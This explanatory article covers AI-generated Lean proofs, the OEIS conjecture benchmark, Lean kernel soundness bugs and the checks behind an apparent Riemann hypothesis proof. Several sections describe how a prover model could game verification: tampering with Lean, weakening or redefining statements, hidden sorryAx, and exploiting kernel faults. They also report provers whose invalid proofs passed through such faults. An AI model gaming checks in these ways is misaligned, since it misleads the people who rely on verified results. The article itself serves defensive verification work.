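Each model had a spending limit per conjecture. Adamczewski also ran a random subset of 100 conjectures with a higher limit and tested the two newest models only on that subset.

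| Model | Limit | Conjectures | Resolved | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 492 | 30% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 492 | 26% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 492 | 22% | $9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 100 | 44% | not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | 100 | 43% | not stated |

The averages appear to cover only the successful runs, since the most expensive success cost $47. If each of Claude Opus 4.8's 345 failures used its full $50, the whole experiment cost about $18,700, or $127 per solved conjecture. The $127 figure is more useful to anyone who does not know in advance which conjectures a model can solve. Each tenfold increase in the spending limit raises the share of conjectures solved by only about ten percentage points. Adamczewski does not report proof lengths, but the proofs are public.

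The models worked in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor, Lean and computer algebra software. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate program for organising the work changed the success rate. AlphaProof Nexus, an earlier system by Tsoukalas and colleagues, had resolved 44 of the same conjectures at a similar cost per success. It kept a population of partial proofs, used other models to rank them, and could call on a separate prover trained for Lean. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that design, because the main language model in AlphaProof Nexus was two to three months older than the best two in Adamczewski's full run.

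AlphaProof Nexus also tried 353 of Paul Erdős's problems, which were harder, and solved 9. These cost more, at a few hundred dollars each, again without counting the failures. In many of the failures, the system moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, or it cited a "known result" that did not exist. A referee would have to notice this gap in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean it remains visible as a `sorry`.

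### How the benchmark checks a proof

Adamczewski's set-up allows for a model that tries to cheat. Every attempt passes through three containers, which are isolated environments without network access.

1. The model works in the first container. It could tamper with Lean or Mathlib there, but only the text of its proof leaves.
2. The second container compiles this text with a clean copy of Lean. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, so this happens away from the final check.
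3. The third container holds the benchmark's own copy of the statement. A program called SafeVerify checks that the submission contains a theorem with the same name and exactly the same type, and that all the definitions in the trusted copy are unchanged. A model therefore cannot prove an easier theorem or redefine a term to make the original one trivial.
4. SafeVerify replays every declaration in the submission through a fresh kernel, in case the submitted code had bypassed the kernel during compilation.
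5. SafeVerify lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The user still has to trust the kernel (which can itself have faults), SafeVerify, the containers and the statement.

Comparator, the tool that the Lean manual recommends, is newer and does the same job. Rute (2025) described it as at best a beta version and called for more testing in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a December 2025 discussion among Lean users. By November 2026, Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation was using it to check every solution. Adamczewski used it to cross-check Claude Opus 4.8's submissions. It accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only for exceeding its resource limits, but did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Together, these results lower the total from 147 to 144.

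The restriction on axioms excludes the command `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code as `bv_decide` does. Participants in Rute's discussion point to several bugs that let people derive contradictions with it. Using the command is not necessarily cheating. The company Harmonic used it in its 2025 Mathematical Olympiad proofs, and a Lean expert who reviewed each use found nothing wrong, but an automatic grader cannot rely on such a review. Without the command, large computations have to run in the kernel, which is one reason to write a fast sieve and prove it correct.

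Checking the axioms has already caught invalid proofs. In some older versions of Lean, a failed proof step could leave a gap without the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, passed because of this fault. The three proofs were for competition problems from miniF2F and PutnamBench.

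In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) later checked the axioms behind every compiled proof in their experiments. On PutnamBench, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 again produced proofs that compiled and contained no visible `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that marks a missing argument. With 128 attempts per problem, this check removed 8 proofs found by plain sampling and 19 found by a tree search. Bodla and Yang do not claim that the search caused the difference.

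### When the statement is wrong

None of these checks establishes whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski announced the results to OEIS contributors in a mailing-list thread, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), and the contributors found errors within hours. Antti Karttunen saw that the disproof of one of his own conjectures relied on a translation that used one sequence in place of another. In a second case, the conjecture was about positive integers, but the Lean version also covered 0, where it fails. The model-written summary of this proof had noted the discrepancy.

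Mistranslated conjectures are often easy to settle, so Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any result that a model produced for less than $5. But cost is an unreliable guide. One conjecture, whose proof cost $10, is that n pentagrams of any size and position divide the plane into at most a(n) regions, where a(n) is the maximum for concentric pentagrams of equal size. The Lean version represents an arrangement only by a natural number C and defines the number of regions as the smaller of C and a(n), so the count can never exceed a(n). Test lemmas would not catch this error, because they check only the terms a(1), a(2) and so on, which may be correct.

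Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review all 44 of their solved conjectures and found no mistranslations. Adamczewski used the statements without further review. Across all his experiments, models have settled 160 of the 492 Lean statements, but the number of OEIS conjectures they have settled is smaller by an unknown amount.

Mistranslation is common in other collections too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Many of the warnings come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula that looks right can mean something else in Lean.

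| Kind of warning | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction that may be cut off at 0 | 796 |
| Function used outside its domain, such as a root of a negative number | 540 |
| Integer division | 538 |
| Improper axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample to the statement | 79 |

Only 398 of the warnings came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, and half of those were axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 proven faults among 5,560 statements. The totals also count several versions of the same benchmark separately, so they do not give an overall error rate.

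Such tests cannot detect other faults. Some translations leave out a hypothesis, drop part of a question, or impose conditions that nothing can satisfy, from which any conclusion follows. Sometimes the source itself is wrong. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, the left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. Swapping x and u on the left side corrects the formula.

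Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with proven faults, and two provers had solved none of them because they were unprovable. After the statements were corrected, the provers solved 3 and 2 of them. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead, and repairing those in the ProofNet benchmark lowered the provers' scores.

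Language models can help find such faults, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean must still make the final decision.

### Settling the statement once

A narrow certificate format, such as the one for gcds, needs this kind of review only once, but the 492 Lean theorems concern 444 different sequences, and each needs a reader who knows what its author meant. If that takes a specialist half an hour, it probably costs more than the average of $10 per success with Claude Opus 4.8.

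Special-purpose checkers would not have avoided the problem here. The questions are so varied that nearly every conjecture would need its own checker, and somebody would have to confirm that each checker tests the right property. The two problems withdrawn from FrontierMath: Open Problems show that this step can also go wrong.

Readers can check a counterexample without relying on the translation into Lean, since anyone can test 5 and 1829 against Sun's original wording. To check one of the 68 general proofs without relying on the translation, a reader has to follow the whole argument.

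## The false Collatz disproof: when the proof checker itself was wrong

A person can catch a bad translation by reading the Lean statement carefully, but this doesn't help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof. In July 2026, the kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

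In Lean, the claim that the conjecture is false could be written

```
def step (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz_false :
    ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1
```

where `step^[k] n` is the result of applying `step` to n k times. If the conjecture fails because some sequence runs in a circle without reaching 1, the numbers in the circle are a certificate that anyone can check by hand. If it fails because a sequence grows forever, only a general proof can show it. A Lean proof of the theorem above doesn't have to name a starting number in either case, so a reader may have no arithmetic to fall back on.

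### 25 to 28 July

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same trick would also have "proved" the conjecture true.

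Gopinathan reported the fault, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. These details come from a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian excerpted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The Lean Language Reference's release notes for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, attribute the bug to a missing type check in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does perform this check, so only a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel could exploit the gap. Honest authors were therefore very unlikely to run into it. De Moura describes the bug as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

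Comparator did not protect its users either, because the exported proof contained the invalid step and the kernel that replayed it had the bug. Rute had warned in December 2025 that an AI might even exploit a true soundness bug in Lean, though he said such technical tricks had been rare.

### Two unrelated faults in one proof

Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel missed, but it had a different bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's disproof contained an expression that the old version of Nanoda wrongly accepted, in the place that the official kernel never inspected.

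A false proof passes two faulty kernels only if their faults let both of them accept every invalid step. A file that proves `False` once through a fault in kernel A and again through a fault in kernel B passes neither kernel, because A rejects the second proof and B rejects the first. In July, a single proof could pass both kernels because the official kernel accepted anything in one place, so whatever went there only had to exploit Nanoda's fault.

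The usual argument for a second checker is that error rates multiply. If each of two kernels accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, then about one invalid proof in a million gets past both. That is excellent protection against a mathematician's honest mistakes. But a system that submits three million different invalid proofs has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past both kernels. If training rewards acceptance, that success also makes the system more likely to submit similar proofs.

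A prover that searches for faults directly needs far fewer than three million attempts. Security then depends on whether any invalid proof exists that both kernels accept, not on how often they accept random invalid proofs. Comparator's page on Reservoir correctly states that, with Nanoda enabled, the user has to assume that Lean's kernel or Nanoda is correct, instead of assuming that Lean's kernel is, but both were incorrect in the versions that accepted the Collatz disproof.

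The postmortem gives three possible explanations for why the two faults came to light so close together. Kumar believes it was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the fix, suggests that models had become strong enough to find such faults. The last two explanations could both be true, since a strong model could also have read the report. The evidence does not settle the matter, but a prover could clearly use a published bug report to attack a checker that has not been updated. De Moura therefore advises users of a second kernel to keep both kernels up to date.

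### Checkers that share mistakes

The two faults in the Collatz disproof were unrelated, but kernels can also share a fault, most obviously when one is copied from the other. Lean4Lean, the kernel written in Lean, had the July fault because its code for these data types was ported from the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares other bugs with the official kernel.

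It helps to have checkers written by different people, but they can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of the logic are hard for everyone. In the Lean Kernel Arena's results from late November, nine entries accepted invalid proofs, 29 times in total across a suite of 97 invalid tests. Six of those errors were on a single test, which, judging by its name, again involves nested data types. Two of the six entries are versions of metalean and two are versions of nanoclo, so four differently named programs made the same error.

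A fault fixed in September shows that a kernel's ancestry doesn't reliably predict which faults it shares with others. The official kernel sometimes treated a proof as ordinary data and so skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, although its author had written it separately. Lean4Lean, the official kernel's close relative, is believed not to have had this fault. Running all three kernels would probably have protected against both faults, but running only the official kernel and Nanoda, the most independent pair, would not have protected against this one.

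### At least eight faults in eight weeks

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* show the Collatz case as part of a longer series of repairs. The table counts each fault once, under the release that first fixed it.

| Lean release (2026) | Soundness faults fixed | Found by | Did they affect Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
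| 4.32.1, 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | no |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | yes |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | 3, and 1 possible | not stated | 1 of them |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | 3 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | not stated |

One of the August faults was in Lean's module system, and one of the September faults was in the runtime, which manages memory while Lean runs. The others were in the kernel itself.

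Exploiting Hulin's fault required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Comparator was unaffected because it exports the proof and checks it in a separate process, without the hostile code. The two faults marked as affecting Comparator could still be exploited through an exported proof. According to the notes for 4.33.0, also running an external checker such as Nanoda would have protected users from both, though for Kumar's fault only if the checker was up to date.

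The runtime fault shows that the trusted base includes more than the kernel's source code. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none are left. The counter is a signed 32-bit number, so it overflows after about 2.1 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, Selsam's models could use this overflow to corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a proof of `False`. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime, whereas any kernel written in Lean has to.

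The other September fault was in how the kernel records which expressions it has found to be equal. Its equality test never wrongly declares two expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to detect that they are. It may therefore confirm that a = b and b = c but not that a = c. The kernel's record filled in such missing equalities, so the result of one check depended on which checks had run before it. A carefully built input used this inconsistency to derive a contradiction. An OpenAI agent later produced two different exploits of the same fault, and Nanoda rejects both.

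As a precaution, the September release also blocks building Lean with versions of the arithmetic library GMP older than 6.3.0, because bugs in them could produce unsound results in rare cases.

People found the faults in the table because they had begun to search for them with strong models. A recently fixed fault may have been in the code for years, so the table is not evidence that Lean suddenly got worse. Searches can also miss faults, so eight is only a lower bound on the number present in July.

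### A false proof that the axiom list exposes

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that did not need a fault in the kernel. The security company was testing a new way of using GPT-5.6 for code review when the model helped it find a mismatch between the Lean definition of a function that extracts part of a string and the function's compiled code. For a one-byte extraction at an enormously distant position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

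Ordinary evaluation in Lean could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code, could prove that it was not. From this contradiction, Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines in Anthropic's genuine formal proof.

The Lean team merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Users who check the axioms were never at risk, since the false proof lists an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The Collatz disproof was more dangerous because it passed Comparator's checks, including its axiom check.

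### More kernels or a smaller kernel

De Moura's answer to the July fault is to have several kernels and fix them quickly. He argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers. Joachim Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in the arena in February, three of them complete and serious. By November, the arena had 36 entries.

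This is a reasonable defence, although the September fault that Nanoda shared weakens the argument about distinct bugs. Each further kernel still shrinks the set of false proofs that all of them accept. The hour between the report and the fix is weaker evidence, because it leaves out the time the fault existed before anyone reported it. The false disproof had been public for three days, and it was recognised as false because its conclusion was absurd. A false proof of something that most mathematicians believe would have attracted much less suspicion.

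Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, blames Lean's design. His post about the incident on his blog, Machine Logic, is titled with his question about Lean, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He adds that he isn't gloating, because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and somebody might discover a monstrous one tomorrow.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types and for recursive functions over them. In Isabelle and HOL Light, programs outside the kernel construct data types from simpler notions and have to prove every property they use. A mistake in such a program makes a proof fail but cannot create a false theorem. Because these programs are outside the kernel, HOL Light's kernel needs only about 500 lines. Paulson's criticism fits the record quite well, since at least four of the 12 kernel-related changes listed for Lean 4.33.0 concern data types of the kind involved in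 the Collatz disproof.

A small kernel is easier to get right, but it is slower at large computations because it has to perform them as long chains of elementary steps. Systems with small kernels also usually discard those steps once the kernel has accepted them, so a second kernel has nothing to check. Lean's kernel is larger, but other kernels can easily recheck Lean's proof terms, which makes the arena possible.

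### Counting lines

Nobody has an exact size for Lean's kernel. The figure of 5,000 lines of C++ given earlier is second-hand. Floris van Doorn (2025), who stressed that he was no great authority, thought it was about 20,000. He added that the border between the kernel and the rest of Lean is not sharp, and that making the kernel as small as possible was not a design goal.

| Checker | Approximate lines |
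|---|---|
| Pratt certificates, in Python | 10 |
| Matchings, in LEDA | 26 |
| Non-planarity, verified C version | 300 |
| All of HOL Light's logic | 500 |
| All of Lean's logic | 5,000 to 20,000 |

A checker for Farkas multipliers is shorter still. In this Python version, `A` and `b` contain the whole-number coefficients of a system Ax ≤ b, and `y` contains the multipliers:

```
def infeasible(A, b, y):
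    rows, cols = range(len(A)), range(len(A[0]))
    return (len(y) == len(b) == len(A)
        and all(v >= 0 for v in y)
        and all(sum(y[i]*A[i][j] for i in rows) == 0 for j in cols)
        and sum(y[i]*b[i] for i in rows) < 0)
```

It tests the signs, the cancellation and the right-hand side, exactly as Farkas' lemma requires, and it is unsound. Take the inequalities

(2⁵³ + 1)x ≤ −3(2⁵³ + 1) and −2⁵³x ≤ 3 · 2⁵³,

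which x = −3 satisfies. If the prover writes both multipliers as 1, the coefficients of x add up to 1 and the checker rejects. If it writes them as 1.0, Python switches to floating-point arithmetic and rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. The coefficients now seem to cancel, the right-hand sides add up to −4, and the checker declares that a system with a solution has none. One more line, requiring every multiplier to be an integer, closes the gap.

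Most programmers could miss this, and a checker written in an afternoon for one project may never have a second reader. The flaw in the published matching checker also went unnoticed, even though the program was very short. In a forum thread started by RebelPotato, a commenter claims to have found soundness bugs in a couple of major verifiers for Metamath, a proof system designed to be as simple as possible. The commenter's explanation is that few people use the system and even fewer read the code. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the other cases.

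By contrast, many people read the code of Lean's kernel, developers can test it on a public collection of invalid proofs, and AI companies now search it for faults. The same kernel checks proofs in every subject. If each of the 492 conjectures from the integer-sequence encyclopedia had needed its own 30-line checker, reviewers would have had 14,760 lines to read, roughly as many as in the kernel, and hardly anyone would have had a reason to read any particular checker.

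Short checkers are still easier to audit, because one person can read and understand an entire 30-line program, which is how one would find the missing integer test. An error in a short checker also does less damage, because a faulty matching checker casts doubt only on matchings, while a faulty kernel casts doubt on every theorem it has accepted.

After Lean's kernel is repaired, the remedy is to recheck old proofs with the corrected version. This is quick for most of them, since even the whole of Mathlib takes about half an hour. But rechecking requires the original evidence, which no longer exists for some of the largest SAT results, such as Szeider's theorem on red and blue colourings.

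## The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines of Lean

Levent Alpöge published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, so a false proof would not have raised the suspicion that the Collatz disproof did. The case for accepting the proof depended entirely on checking it.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, this is the sum

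ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is exactly one differentiable way to extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line in the complex plane.

These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from its expected value. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, a theorem of Lowell Schoenfeld limits this error to about 1.1 million, and it gives similar limits for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

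### Only a disproof could have been short

The hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, so nobody can prove it by checking them one at a time. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had verified about the first 12 trillion by 2020, but the next one could still have been an exception. In August 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line. Even a proportion of 100% would allow exceptions, just as perfect squares exist although their share of the whole numbers tends to zero. A short list of Farkas multipliers can rule out infinitely many points, but nobody knows a comparable certificate for the zeros of the zeta function.

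A counterexample would have been much easier to certify. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if any were off it, at least one would lie to its right. The certificate could be the corners of a small rectangle that contains this zero and lies entirely to the right of the line. As s goes once around the rectangle's edge, ζ(s) traces a closed curve, and the number of times it winds around 0 equals the number of zeros inside the rectangle. A checker would compute ζ at enough points on the edge, with strict error bounds, to count the turns. A count of one or more would refute the hypothesis.

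Jeffrey Lagarias found an even simpler form in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ for every n ≥ 1.

For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A single whole number that violated the inequality would have disproved the hypothesis, though it might have been too large to find or write down.

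### The release of 20 November

Alpöge posted the proof on his website with a four-page note. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He did not publish an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he considered it unreadable.

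The work took about six weeks. A timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled starts on 6 October with "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with "GRH", for the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The first entry refers to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity M at each of N points, then N is at most d/M, so a high multiplicity gives a strong bound. Mathematicians usually prove high multiplicity by taking derivatives, which have no useful equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He credits Claude with working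 out how long the chain must be, which is about √X when the sum over primes has size X. He warns that his description "might make zero sense", because he based it on a machine-written summary and is not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version of Claude he used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes, and there is no public figure for the computation or its cost. The closest comparison is OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, which took 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it. They produced about 130 billion tokens of output. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported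 cost of OpenAI's proof as $15 million. Because the company, problem and method were all different, these figures suggest at most that such proofs can cost millions of dollars.

### Four questions about the Lean code

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any theorem supposedly checked in Lean, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it could be exploiting a fault in Lean. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), concluded that the proof passed all four tests. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, is the most detailed record of the tests.

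Mathlib already contained the statement, as a short definition named `RiemannHypothesis`. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that every complex zero s of Mathlib's function `riemannZeta`, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The definition also excludes s = 1, because zeta has no value there but a Lean function must return one for every input. Mathlib's conventional value at s = 1 is about −0.98, which is not zero, so the exclusion makes no difference.

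The definition of `riemannZeta` also has to be right. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind Mathlib's statement. That project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is some evidence for the definition, since a badly wrong one would probably have caused trouble in that proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude helped choose the statement, so it doesn't have the main weakness of the machine-translated OEIS conjectures.

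Few famous statements are as easy to review as the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard's post mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind the theorem's statement take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

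Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors. He confirmed that the five main theorems, which include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, because a proof could otherwise rely on an altered definition.

To test whether the code proves the right statement, the community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly.

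For the last question, the testers exported the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run code that interferes with a checker. The export is 61,570,595,788 bytes, roughly ten times the size of Mathlib's. The Pythagorean triples refutation was more than 3,000 times larger. ENTER.CO reports that someone rebuilt the proof on a machine with no network connection and obtained the same export, byte for byte.

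Sutherland's record for the first day lists these runs:

| Checker | Input | Finished (UTC) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | compiled files | about 18:17 | not stated |
| nanoda | export | 19:05 | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | export | 21:19 | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | compiled files | about 21:55 | not stated |
| Official kernel | export | still running at 22:05 | – |

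All four completed runs accepted the proof. Lean4lean at first failed to check five files because they exceeded its limit on computation steps, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run.

The official kernel's run on the compiled files is weaker evidence than it seems. Alpöge's files use Lean 4.33.1, but Lean 4.34.0, released in September, repaired three soundness faults. Unless the older version received the same repairs, its kernel still had those faults, so the runs on the export matter more. ENTER.CO reports that two runs with the official kernel were still unfinished on 22 November, although the joint statement of 21 November lists that kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Someone else may have finished sooner, since dozens of people had built the same file.

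### What the proofs about con-leche and con-ron establish

Nanoda and the official kernel have both accepted false proofs in the past, and one of the September faults affected both. Joachim Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot make this kind of mistake. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he began in July with something closer to a certifying algorithm, a program that justified every step of every check in a small system of set theory. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the justifications made it too slow. Con-leche instead has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept.

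The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each expression e stands for a set [e], and if con-leche accepts that e has type t, then [e] is a member of [t]. The type `False` stands for the empty set. A proof of `False` would be a term of that type, so if con-leche accepted one, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

This rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure, including the kind behind the Collatz disproof. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent, which would affect every correct kernel. It does not slow con-leche down. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib.

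De Moura also explains what the guarantee leaves open:

- The soundness proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent.
- The official Lean kernel checked the soundness proof, so a fault there could in principle have let a wrong one through.
- Con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler, its runtime and its arithmetic on large integers.

Con-ron deals with the last of these. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same checking procedure. An error would now have to affect the compiler or runtime of both Lean and Rust, which is unlikely. For example, the reference-counting overflow that OpenAI's models exploited in September exists only in Lean's runtime.

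A cleverer proof could not remove the assumption about set theory, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The assumption is that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent when we add the claim that infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when this extended set theory is. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove the stronger result that Lean and the extended set theory have exactly the same theorems for a large class of statements, including everything in ordinary arithmetic.

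A reader who doubts that such enormous sizes exist can still accept the Riemann hypothesis if they believe the extended set theory is consistent. Lagarias's criterion implies that if the hypothesis were false, some whole number n would break the inequality, and a finite calculation would prove that it does. That calculation could be carried out in the extended set theory, so the theory would prove the hypothesis false. But Bresolin and Mamino's theorem shows that the theory also proves the hypothesis true, so the theory would be inconsistent.

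The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the export because they did not support one of its data types. They were sound but incomplete, so this kind of failure is not evidence against a proof. The table lists a newer version of con-leche that did support the type. The joint statement lists con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof by the next day.

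Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. It wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland ran his tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a serious problem if the result depended on con-leche alone, but people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, and the official kernel checks con-leche's soundness proof like any other. Breitner also regards the danger that an AI would exploit a bug in Lean as theoretical so far. He has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to.

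### Verified and not yet understood

Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. The mathematician James Maynard told the New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain", as Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at about zero.

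The twelve referees of Thomas Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture were similarly confident. After four years of work, they said they were 99% sure of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales wanted more certainty, so he worked on a formal proof from 2003 to 2014. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first and checking it took about a day, but referees have no human-readable proof to review.

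This is also an obstacle to the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for the problem. Somebody must first write a paper and publish it in a qualifying outlet. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

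No error has been found so far. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found none, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Breitner's account of 3 December mentions none. Rubinstein has also published a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk. Techno-Science reports that other researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, and somebody may find a much shorter proof.

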